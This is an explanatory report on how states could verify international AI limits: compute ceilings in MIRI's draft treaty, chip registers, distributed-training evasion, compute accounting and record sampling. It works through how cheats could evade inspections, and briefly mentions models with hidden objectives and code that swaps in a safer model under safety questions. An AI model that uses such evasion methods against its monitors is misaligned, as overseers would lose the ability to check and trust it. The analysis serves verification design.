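# Verifying International Limits on AI: Bans on Uses Compared with Limits on Development

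## What inspectors would have to establish under each kind of rule

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) could ban certain uses of AI, such as choosing military targets or watching whole populations, regardless of which model is used. Or they could limit how models are built and run, for example by capping the amount of computation used to build a new one. A government that signs either kind of agreement will want to know whether the others are complying, and what it can find out depends heavily on which kind it signed.

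A state that trains a large AI model on tens of thousands of specialised chips needs a big building to house them, enough electricity to run them and a great deal of money. A foreign government could photograph the data centre from orbit while it was still being built. Use of an existing model can be much harder to detect. If an intelligence officer in the same state gave a model the files of 100,000 residents and asked it to rank them for arrest, the foreign government would probably see either nothing or a wave of arrests, which would look much the same if clerks had drawn up the list by hand.

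### Building a model and using one

The models at issue are general-purpose, so the same one can write software, translate intercepted messages or sort police files without anyone rebuilding it for each job. Developers train such a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. They then usually fine-tune it with a smaller round of training that shapes its behaviour. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. Deployment is putting it into service somewhere, at some scale and with some set of safeguards. All of this uses compute, which means both the chips and the number of arithmetic operations they perform.

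Building a model takes far more compute than using one. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study by Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford and partner institutions, estimates that building the largest models takes tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone with a copy of a finished open model can modify it and run it on a small scale on consumer hardware for thousands of dollars. The gap is not fixed, since newer "reasoning" models use more compute at inference to get better answers. Still, one officer using a model for an afternoon needs very little compute compared with a training run.

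Who else has a record of the use depends on where the model runs. A hosted service runs on the supplier's machines and customers reach it over a network, so the supplier can log their requests. If the intelligence officer used a hosted service, the supplier may have the request word for word. With on-premises use, the model runs on the customer's own machines, where the supplier can't see the requests. Only people who work for the agency could then show what happened.

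Verification schemes also distinguish declared activity, which a state has reported to the other parties, from undeclared activity, which it has not. Inspectors can check a declaration item by item, but they have no list of what it omits.

### What a state can learn alone

Verification is any process by which a state gains evidence of whether another state is keeping an agreement. This evidence need not amount to proof. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe processes or tools that give one party greater confidence in another's compliance. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that verification also matters before an agreement is signed, because states may be much more willing to agree on rules that they can reliably check.

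A state can gather some of that evidence without the other side's help, through satellites, human sources or hacking, and sometimes this is enough. Harack and colleagues cite the naval treaties of the early twentieth century, which needed no inspectors because nobody thought a state could hide a naval build-up. They also cite the nuclear arms agreements before the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which each superpower checked from the outside.

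For AI it probably isn't enough, whether the rule limits training or use. Satellite pictures show the rough size of a data centre, and other sources may reveal roughly what hardware is inside. But the same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions or do scientific calculations. The photograph in the opening example therefore shows that a state could train a large model on that site, but not that it did. A state could also spread one training run over several smaller sites. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic premise, that this would reduce efficiency only slightly. Inspectors would then have to work out whether jobs in different buildings, at different times, belonged to the same model. Spies may occasionally supply such details, but a treaty partner can't count on them year after year.

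The alternative is cooperative verification, in which the state under scrutiny opens a site, hands over records or accepts monitoring devices on its hardware. This access can also expose secrets that a rival could exploit, an old problem in arms control. The easier the evidence is to forge, the less inspectors can rely on it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on recording the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips, has the verifying side check whether the other state could have tampered with the process that produced the evidence, and whether that state's claims are accurate and consistent with one another.

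### Why it is hard to show that something did not happen

A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it. Proving that it lacks the capability, or that no team in the country is working on it, is much harder because no single demonstration would be enough. Researchers who test AI models face a similar problem. *Position* (2026), a paper on safety testing, argues that even well-executed tests of a model's behaviour cannot support claims of absence, such as the claim that the model has no hidden objectives. The tests may find nothing only because the testers tried the wrong things.

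Under both kinds of rule, inspectors would have to establish that something has not happened, such as an undeclared training run above the ceiling or the use of AI to rank people for arrest. For training, they can avoid part of this difficulty because chips are physical and finite. The more of a state's computing power inspectors can match to declared and permitted work, the less remains for anything hidden.

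Some round, invented numbers show how far this gets them. If a state has K chips that each perform r operations per second, then in T seconds they can perform at most C = K × r × T operations. If inspectors can account for D of these, any hidden work on those chips is no larger than C − D. Take 10,000 chips at 10^15 operations per second for 30 days, which gives about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. If inspectors account for 95% of that, about 1.3 × 10^24 remain. Under a rule against undeclared runs above 10^25 operations, the state passes for that month, even though nobody knows what the remaining 5% was for. (A patient cheat could save up the leftovers, but would need about eight months of them.)

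For the arrest list, suppose each of the 100,000 files is 2,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a language model reads) and the model has 100 billion parameters (its internal numbers). Reading one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the whole job takes about 4 × 10^19 operations. One of those chips could do it in 11 hours. The unexplained 5% could contain more than 30,000 such jobs. To rule out even one by counting operations, inspectors would have to account for the month's computation to within about two parts in a million, which no plausible inspection could do. To detect the ranking, they would need to know what the computation was for.

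Even for training, a count may be incomplete, because the state may own chips that nobody else knows about. Harack and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that money and skilled people are limited, so a country that commits them to known chip production has fewer left for a secret production line. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives two more reasons to start with hardware. Large clusters of chips are easier to detect than data or algorithms, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

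### From a policy goal to a checkable claim

Negotiators tend to start from goals that nobody can inspect, such as slowing an arms race or keeping AI out of political repression. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by US, Chinese and European authors, examines how to turn goals for governing AI into "concrete, checkable claims". It groups verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the available tools include audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, and hardware that attests to what a developer has done.

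A claim is checkable if it concerns observable things and some obtainable evidence would count against it. Much diplomatic language does not meet this standard. Harack and colleagues set aside agreements solely about beliefs or intentions, since other states cannot observe those.

A training limit converts fairly easily into a claim that inspectors can check. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* uses a demanding example, a US-China agreement under which each side must declare in advance, and accept monitoring of, any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips. The claim might read, "Since 1 January, no covered chip in this country has taken part in a training run of more than X operations that we did not declare." Every term in it refers to hardware or arithmetic, though lawyers would argue over which chips count and where one run ends and the next begins. amodo's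 *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* gives a narrower claim, that a given set of chips is doing only inference and no training.

For the arrest list, the obvious claim to verify would be that no police or intelligence agency in the country has used an AI model to rank people for arrest. This is nearly impossible to check because it covers every model, machine and official there. It also depends on what the ranking was for, since the same software could rank the same residents from much the same files to decide whom to vaccinate first.

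Negotiators could tighten the claim to read, "Every request from the interior ministry to an AI model passes through one gateway, the gateway keeps a record that nobody can alter unnoticed, and no request in the record asks for a ranking of people for arrest." Inspectors could check this. Dong's commentary *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, describes records of roughly this type, which preserve which model someone ran, what tools it used and what actions it took. But the claim now covers only the gateway, so the record would miss an officer using a downloaded model on a separate machine. Making the use ban checkable has turned much of it into a rule about declared systems, which is close to a deployment limit.

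*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, separates three questions: where chips are, who is using them and whether that use is prohibited. Inspectors can go a long way towards verifying a ceiling on training by establishing the location and quantity of chips, but to verify a use ban they have to establish what the chips are being used for. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists, among the things states could verify, whether an AI system was in use in a particular industry, such as the military. That would reveal more about the user than the purpose, since a defence ministry may be running a model to choose targets or to schedule lorry repairs.

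Development limits are still hard to verify, and it may be possible to verify some use bans. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, whether for training or inference, but could after about five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verifiability for AI-enabled weapons. On their account, verification depends heavily on whether the computation happens in a place that both sides have agreed to monitor.

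### The state of diplomacy in late 2026

No treaty yet imposes verified limits of either kind on general-purpose AI. Under one proposed agreement, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). However, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of*, by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), notes that their leaders' summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement. President Trump opposed global regulation of AI at a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons have not yet produced a treaty.

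The nearest thing to a use rule between the two powers came the next day, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Trump and President Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Eight days later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how this would work. It also described the pledge as one against AI launching *major* strikes on its own, which is a much narrower promise than Bessent's. Nobody could check either version until the two governments settled which one they meant and what would count as involvement, including whether it would be enough for an officer to approve a machine's recommendation in two seconds.

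### Five questions for every case

There is no treaty record to study, so the evidence has to come from proposed regimes for computing power, settings in which states' use of AI came to light or led to dispute, and states' reports about themselves. The same five questions apply to each.

1. What does the rule forbid? Where no rule existed at the time, the question is what a plausible ban would have covered. Small changes of wording matter, as the two versions of the Trump-Xi pledge show.
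2. What trace does the act leave? It might be electricity consumption, a server log, a contract, a leaked file or the wreckage of a drone.
3. Who holds the trace? A log in the hands of a foreign supplier is a very different prospect from one in the ministry that stands accused.
4. How does the trace surface, and how soon? Nuclear inspectors set the frequency of their checks partly by how long a state would need to build a bomb. A ranking for arrest takes hours, so evidence that arrives a year later can support a protest or a sanction but can't stop the arrests. Some evidence never surfaces at all, because a government that learned of a violation by spying may stay silent to protect its source.
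5. How sure can an outsider be? For use bans this includes attribution, meaning whether a given decision came from an AI system, from which one, and on whose behalf. Certainty is never complete. US Secretary of State George Shultz told senators as much in 1988 about the INF Treaty, while arguing that its checks were good enough. How much certainty states demand also depends on what a hidden violation could cost them: they accepted a ban on biological weapons with no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret breaches would seriously threaten them.

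## A ceiling on the computing power used for training

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft treaty to stop anyone building powerful AI, which MIRI argues would most likely kill everyone if built under current conditions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ceiling on the computation that any training run may use, and explains how the United States and China could each check that the other was staying below it. The researchers would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training a model, so they use the number of operations as a proxy.

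### The rules in the draft

The draft would make training runs above 10^24 operations illegal. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total operations, then wait for written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. "Training" includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks), so a developer could not avoid the ceiling by moving computation to a later stage.

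The ceiling is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues set it this low partly to allow for improvements in algorithms. By their count, 50 to 100 models had passed it by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of these. The draft would let people run them, including for harmful purposes, but would cap further training of them at 10^23 operations.

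To make the ceiling checkable, states would also have to register their chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that was a standard choice for AI work in 2025, when 16 of them cost about $500,000. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would submit a register of these chips with their location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre and then do the harder job of checking what the chips were running.

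The draft also restricts research that would let developers get more out of less computation, because such research could reduce the number of chips needed to train a model of a given capability.

### From operations to chips and megawatts

To turn the earlier count of what a set of chips could do at most into the size of a real training run takes one more factor, utilisation, which is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice:

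operations = chips × speed × utilisation × time

An H100 can perform 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second at the precision the draft uses for counting. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose each achieves 40% of that rate, or about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. At that speed, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days (7.8 million seconds).

A run of 10^26 operations, the size at which California's AI law SB 53 starts to apply, would therefore take about 32,000 chips for 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip they would draw 45 megawatts. (Scher and colleagues give 700 watts for an H100 by itself. The rest is an allowance for servers, networking and cooling.)

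MIRI's ceiling is one-hundredth of that. A training run of 10^24 operations would take about 320 of the same chips and 450 kilowatts, so a state could break the treaty with equipment that would fill only a small part of the first site.

### What shows from outside

Large sites are hard to hide. A building with more than 10,000 H100s usually has a big footprint, its own electrical substation and a heat signature that thermal cameras can detect. The transmission lines that feed comparable industrial plants show up even in public satellite images. A state could bury the cables, but the digging would be slow and also visible to satellites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) also considers the largest sites impossible to conceal, and cites work by the research group Epoch AI on tracking them through satellite imagery and the power grid.

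So a foreign government would probably notice the 32,000-chip site being built. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. The 320 chips that matter for the treaty fall between 100 and 1,000, a range where they expect satellites to help little or not at all and power monitoring not to help.

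Estimating a country's total capacity doesn't solve this problem. Suppose analysts put its AI data centres at 5,000 megawatts and could be wrong by 10% either way (both figures are invented). That 500-megawatt error would power 11 runs of 10^26 operations at once, or about 1,100 runs at MIRI's ceiling. In 1963 governments left underground nuclear tests out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty because they were hard to detect. MIRI's draft, by contrast, covers runs that are far too small to see from orbit, so most of the evidence has to come from other sources.

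### Counting chips and looking for the missing ones

Scher and Thiergart recommended in 2024 that verifiers rely mainly on tracking chips and less on searching for secret data centres. Hidden sites may be hard to detect, and several can work together as one, whereas the chips come from a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most of them, and only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced ones.

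The simplest first step would be for inspectors to visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. Chips could also report their own location by exchanging messages with servers around the world, because the delays would show roughly where each chip was. But a chip would have to sign those messages with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be anywhere. Scher and colleagues expect that hardware secure enough for location reporting would take another two to five years to develop.

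Inspectors can also compare a register of serial numbers with sales records. If a distributor sold a ministry 2,000 chips and the register shows 1,500, the ministry has to explain the other 500. This check is weak for chips that disappeared from records before the treaty began. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the low figure is about 300 times the number needed for a 90-day training run at the ceiling, and the wide range suggests that little is known about this stock.

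The draft's appendix has a schedule for finding clusters, starting with the largest. The schedule assumes chips that run at lower precision and deliver about 10^15 useful operations per second, more than the chips in the example above.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Target for finding it | Value of satellite and aerial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | day 1 | high |
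| 10,000 | 28 hours | day 1 | high |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 | some |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 | none |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 | none |

Intelligence agencies probably already know about the very largest clusters. The plan is to find every other cluster at about the time it could first break the ceiling, or slightly before, which leaves almost no margin for delay. The plan is also hard to reconcile with the treaty text, which gives states 120 days to register everything, including small clusters that the appendix expects to take up to two years to find.

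An undeclared site would most likely be discovered through a discrepancy in records or because somebody talked. If an aluminium smelter drew a suspicious amount of power, inspectors could visit and easily see whether it had been turned into a data centre. They could also interview the technicians who install cooling systems, or follow the trade in second-hand and smuggled chips. The draft would also protect whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers and supply-chain records as very useful for international checks at every cluster size down to 16 H100s.

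A government with a specific suspicion could ask for a challenge inspection. The accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours, and until then foreign officials could watch it and search vehicles as they left. But the treaty's Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China. As written, the treaty would let either of them veto an inspection of its own territory, so the check would be weakest against the two countries that most need to convince each other. This may be a drafting slip, because MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) says that council members could simply carry out inspections, either at random or on suspicion.

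### When the same model takes fewer chips

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computation, whereas all of the above assumes that dangerous models will keep needing about the same amount. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. A later study by Ho and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), puts the factor at about six.

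If the computation needed fell sixfold each year, a developer could match the 10^26 run a year later with 1.7 × 10^25 operations. Over 90 days, this would take about 5,400 chips and 7.5 megawatts, compared with 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts for the original run. After a second year, it would take about 900 chips and 1.25 megawatts. In two years, the site required would shrink from one that foreign intelligence would almost certainly find to one that it could easily miss. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

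On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. He also thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in one run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers also need it for experiments and for generating training data. A cap on single runs does not limit these other uses.

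The disclosure suggests that laws that start at 10^26 miss some of the leading models. Its implications for a treaty are less clear. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called it really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that the word "most" means Anthropic's strongest models could have used more, and that what matters is how much computation the dangerous capabilities need.

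Both arguments seem to have merit. A model trained with 10^26 operations still uses 100 times as many as MIRI's ceiling allows. But developers could build an equally capable model under the ceiling after about 2.6 years if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, or about 4.2 years if it improves threefold. Both periods are much shorter than the halt Scher and colleagues want, which could last for decades.

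### Splitting a run between many small sites

In ordinary training, the chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's internal numbers over links that carry 400 gigabits per second or more, which is why developers put them in one building. Newer methods, known as DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), need much less traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, compresses its changes and then averages them with those from other sites. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, built a simulator to test whether a cheat could train a model this way with each site limited to 16 H100-equivalents and 100 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a home internet connection.

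Splitting the training across small sites is possible but wasteful. In the simulator, the cheapest way to reach 10^25 operations is to run 34 sites with 16 chips each for about two years. Together they perform 2.7 × 10^25 operations, but because the separate copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, this is equivalent to only about 37% as many operations in one place, or 10^25. Each site also has too little memory for a model of the ideal size. After a correction for that, the result is about as good as a model of the ideal size trained with 6.4 × 10^24 operations. The hardware would cost $31 million, about three times as much as a single cluster.

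Costs rise steeply from there. A distributed run of 10^26 operations would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion, and the model would only be as good as one trained normally with 2.1 × 10^25 operations. But evading MIRI's ceiling is cheap, since two sites with 16 H100s each would pass 10^24 operations for $1.6 million.

Nobody has tried this at the larger scales. The biggest published run of this type, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, and Rahman fitted the simulator's main efficiency factors to experiments with 16 or fewer copies of a model. The figures for thousands of sites are therefore a long extrapolation, and Rahman says they are very uncertain above 10^26 operations. The two-site case is only two or three times larger than Covenant-72B. The treaty's ceiling is, unfortunately, in the range where the estimates are most reliable.

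The original draft already prohibited this, because it counted chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are. But a violation is hard to prove. If an inspector finds 16 chips in a basement, they are legal on their own, and the owner can deny that they were part of a larger cluster.

In April 2026 MIRI amended the definition so that states would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. Every small site needs to hold a lot of the model in memory, so evaders would favour chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. Fifty older A100 chips, for instance, have slightly less computing power than 16 H100s but hold 4,000 gigabytes of memory. Under the new test, an unregistered site could have only 16 A100s. MIRI calculates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five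 times as many sites. Technicians would have to set up and maintain tens of thousands of sites, and any technician might report the project.

The change does much less about small violations. Sixteen H100s have exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so Rahman's two-site run would still escape registration. This may not matter much at first, because Scher and colleagues chose a ceiling they believe is below the danger level for current algorithms, but it would matter more with each year of efficiency gains.

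Researchers partly disagree about other countermeasures. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, though it acknowledges that competent adversaries might evade detection. Rahman thinks traffic monitoring would probably fail for that reason, and has more confidence in chip tracking, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. Satellites are already almost useless for verifying a ceiling as low as MIRI's.

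### Lower limits and limits on research

One response is to lower the thresholds. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that legal duties on large developers should start at 10^25 operations, according to 机器之心. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the ceiling immediately in an emergency, but the United States and China would both have to agree to keep it lower for more than 30 days.

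To hold model capabilities to the same level, inspectors would have to shrink the largest unregistered cluster allowed as fast as algorithms improve. If the limit starts at 16 H100s and efficiency triples each year, it falls to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the limit falls below a single chip within two years. Scher and colleagues accept that any regime short of a draconian one would last only a few years if such trends continued, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. *is a pause enforceable new paper out*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that every policy of this kind has a breakdown point, a training run size too small for anyone to police.

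Another option is to limit something more closely tied to the danger than computing power is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan objects that this misses whatever the model gains from reinforcement learning. A developer could also make the figure look worse at almost no commercial cost. Kaplan would add tests of finished models, with independent evaluators working inside the companies. These measures would probably track dangerous abilities better than a count of operations does. But no foreign government could estimate their results from a photograph or a sales record, so a rival state would depend entirely on access to the companies.

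MIRI's draft would slow algorithmic progress by restricting research into more efficient training, distributed training, better AI chips and forms of AI other than machine learning. Verifiers could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff by their estimate, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Inspectors would also read the code for every declared training run above 10^22 operations and allow only techniques on an approved list. Finding an unfamiliar and better technique in that code would be evidence that somebody had done banned research.

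This would probably catch a large programme but might miss a small one. Scher and colleagues admit that work on alternative kinds of AI might need only a few researchers and commonly available hardware. An improved algorithm has no heat signature or serial number, so inspectors would have to rely on evidence such as files and the testimony of insiders. This makes the research ban much more like a ban on ranking people for arrest than like a ceiling on training. Yet the ceiling depends on the research ban, because if the ban fails, inspectors can count every chip correctly and still miss a dangerous model.

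### The five questions for this rule

1. What does the rule forbid? It forbids training runs above 10^24 operations and unregistered clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. The ban on unregistered clusters is easier to enforce, because an inspector who finds 200 undeclared chips in one building has found a violation without knowing what they were doing.
2. What trace does the act leave? A run on tens of thousands of chips needs buildings, substations and power lines. A run just over the ceiling may leave only purchase records, a few hundred chips and the memories of the people who installed them.
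3. Who holds the trace? Foreign governments have their own satellite pictures, and chip designers, manufacturers and distributors, often outside the accused state, have sales records. The state itself controls the sites and most of the witnesses.
4. How does the trace surface, and how soon? A large data centre is visible during construction, probably months before anyone can train a model there. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could pass the ceiling in 12 days, and 320 chips could do so in the 90 days between two updates of the register. Evidence from a whistleblower might well arrive after the run had finished, when the model was already a file that people could copy.
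5. How sure can an outsider be? With working inspections, a government could be fairly confident that a rival had no secret site with 30,000 chips. It could be much less confident about 300. Attribution is simpler than for a use ban, since whoever controls the chips is responsible for them, but finding one small site would not prove that it belonged to a larger run.

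## Rules on what declared data centres may run

A deployment limit could require declared data centres to run only approved models and approved workloads. A workload is any job the chips do, such as answering customers' questions or simulating the weather. Foreign inspectors could count the chips at a site, find none missing, and still not know what the chips are doing. To check compliance, they would need evidence about the computations, which operators usually want to keep secret.

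*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, July 2025) gives one of the most detailed plans for collecting that evidence. This working paper from RAND, a US research organisation, draws on existing literature and on interviews with 18 experts in areas such as computer security, chip hardware and international relations. It covers AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. It mostly excludes smaller jobs, which limits its usefulness for verifying use bans.

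### Four claims to check

Baker and colleagues started from a framework that nuclear inspectors use and divided the job into four claims:

- The operator really did the work it declared.
- That work complied with the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- The state has no undeclared data centres, or scattered collections of chips, large enough to matter.

An operator can declare its work accurately and still break the rules. For example, it might declare training data that contains banned biological sequences and hope that nobody notices them. Inspectors therefore have to check both that a declaration is accurate and that the declared work was allowed. The search for undeclared sites is the same as under a ceiling on training.

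A careful cheat would try to evade the weakest check. If inspectors have a 90% chance of spotting a false declaration but only a 20% chance of noticing undeclared work at a declared site, their chance of catching the cheat is about 20%. A cheat could also split a violation between a declared site and a hidden one. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the size of the violation inspectors are trying to rule out.

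### From a declaration to a rerun

The operator first declares what it will run. For a site that serves finished models, Harack and colleagues call this an inference plan. It could include the model's fingerprint (a code that changes if anyone alters the model), the chips it will run on, the topics it may handle, a cap on computation and separate rules for different groups of users. The operator would also keep a transcript of every request and answer.

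Either a security feature inside the AI chip or a separate device on the network then turns each record into a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the record's content without revealing it. The inspectors receive the codes and the operator keeps the records. If the operator later changes even one word of a record, it will no longer match its code. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the records would add about 0.01% to the cost of running a large model on the same data.

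The inspectors choose at random which records to examine, and they do so only after the codes exist. If the operator knew in advance which requests they would pick, it could behave properly on those and cheat on the rest. Letting the operator draw the sample by a fixed rule, such as keeping only records whose code starts with three zeros, would also be risky. The operator could make tiny changes to a forbidden record until its code fell outside the sample.

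The operator then sends the chosen records to a facility that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, perhaps in a third country, that both sides inspect and guard. Nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Computers there would run the declared model on the sampled requests, compare the answers with the records and check whether the requests were allowed. The inspectors might learn only whether each record passed.

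Sometimes a person may have to look at the data, and the two sides can't wipe that person's memory as they can a computer's. Harack and colleagues consider having human assessors live and work in isolation for years afterwards, but conclude that this would be unworkable in most cases.

Even an honest operator may get different results when rerunning the same work. Chips round off numbers, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the model may then choose a different word. Many models also pick words partly at random, and some give answers that depend on which other requests the chips are handling. Baker and colleagues list six such obstacles for inference and think operators can remove all of them fairly easily, for example by recording the random choices, rerunning whole batches of requests and using whole-number arithmetic.

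Training is harder to repeat exactly, although Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on infrastructure that gives the same results every time. Inspectors could check a run by picking two consecutive saved versions of the model at random and redoing only the training between them.

A successful rerun could still be misleading. An operator might submit a "training" program that only copies a finished model's numbers out of a data file, or code that swaps in a safer model whenever a question is about safety. Experiments by Choi and colleagues (2023) support some defences, such as making the operator start training from random numbers and use its data in a random order. Baker and colleagues note that these defences have had only limited testing and that new attacks remain possible.

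### Making the hours add up

Reruns can show that declared work took place, but not that nothing else did. For that, inspectors would compare the chip time the site used with the chip time its declared work needed. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. In its simplest version:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (top speed per hour × utilisation)

In an example with invented figures, power meters at the 10,000-chip site show that its chips were active for 6 million chip-hours in a month. Each chip has a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, or 3.6 × 10^18 per hour. The operator declares 1.08 × 10^25 operations and says that the chips averaged 50% of their top speed. At that average speed, the declared operations would take exactly 6 million chip-hours, which matches the meter readings.

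But if the site's engineers had secretly reached 60% utilisation, the declared work would have taken only 5 million chip-hours. In the remaining million, the chips could have performed about 2.2 × 10^24 other operations, more than twice MIRI's proposed ceiling for a training run. Inspectors could guard against this by assuming 60% from the start, but then an honest operator whose chips averaged 50% would have a million chip-hours it couldn't explain. Utilisation is hard to judge from outside. Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, hardware and software.

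Power readings give only a rough measure of how many operations a chip has performed, because power use also depends on the chip's temperature, the type of arithmetic and how often it fetches data from memory. Inspectors could instead compare the pattern of power use and network traffic over time with the pattern they would expect from the declared work. Baker and colleagues think that such measurements may distinguish training from inference, but that these categories are too broad to verify rules about particular kinds of training or inference. A power meter would probably not distinguish an approved model from an unapproved one of the same design and size.

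A cheat could also pad its declaration with work that never happened, by claiming the same job twice or by including calculations that have no effect on the result. Inspectors can search for duplicates fairly easily, but useless calculations are harder to spot. Baker and colleagues conclude that monitoring from outside the chips works best where states can tolerate a small share of undeclared computation.

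### What random samples find

Rerunning everything would cost too much, so Harack and colleagues suggest checking a random subset. If a fraction f of the records is forbidden and inspectors examine n of them, the chance of finding at least one forbidden record is

1 − (1 − f)^n

This assumes that inspectors recognise a forbidden record whenever they see one. Each record might cover a short slice of chip time for training, or one request for inference.

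| Hidden activity | Forbidden share | Samples | Chance of finding any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run filling 5% of chip time | 1 in 20 | 60 | 95% |
| Training run filling 0.5% of chip time | 1 in 200 | 60 | 26% |
| 100,000 requests among a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 95% |
| 1,000 requests among a billion | 1 in a million | 1 million | 63% |
| One request among a billion | 1 in a billion | 1 million | 0.1% |

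Sampling works very well for detecting a large training run but is almost useless for finding a single forbidden request. If a run takes up 5% of the site's computing time, 60 random checks give a 95% chance of detecting it, however many chips the site has. To have the same chance of finding one forbidden request among a billion, inspectors would have to examine 950 million of them.

The intelligence officer who wants to rank 100,000 residents for arrest falls in between. If the officer sends each resident's file as a separate request, a sample of 30,000 requests would probably include at least one of them. If the officer puts 100 files in each request, there are only 1,000 requests to find, and even a sample of a million could easily miss them all.

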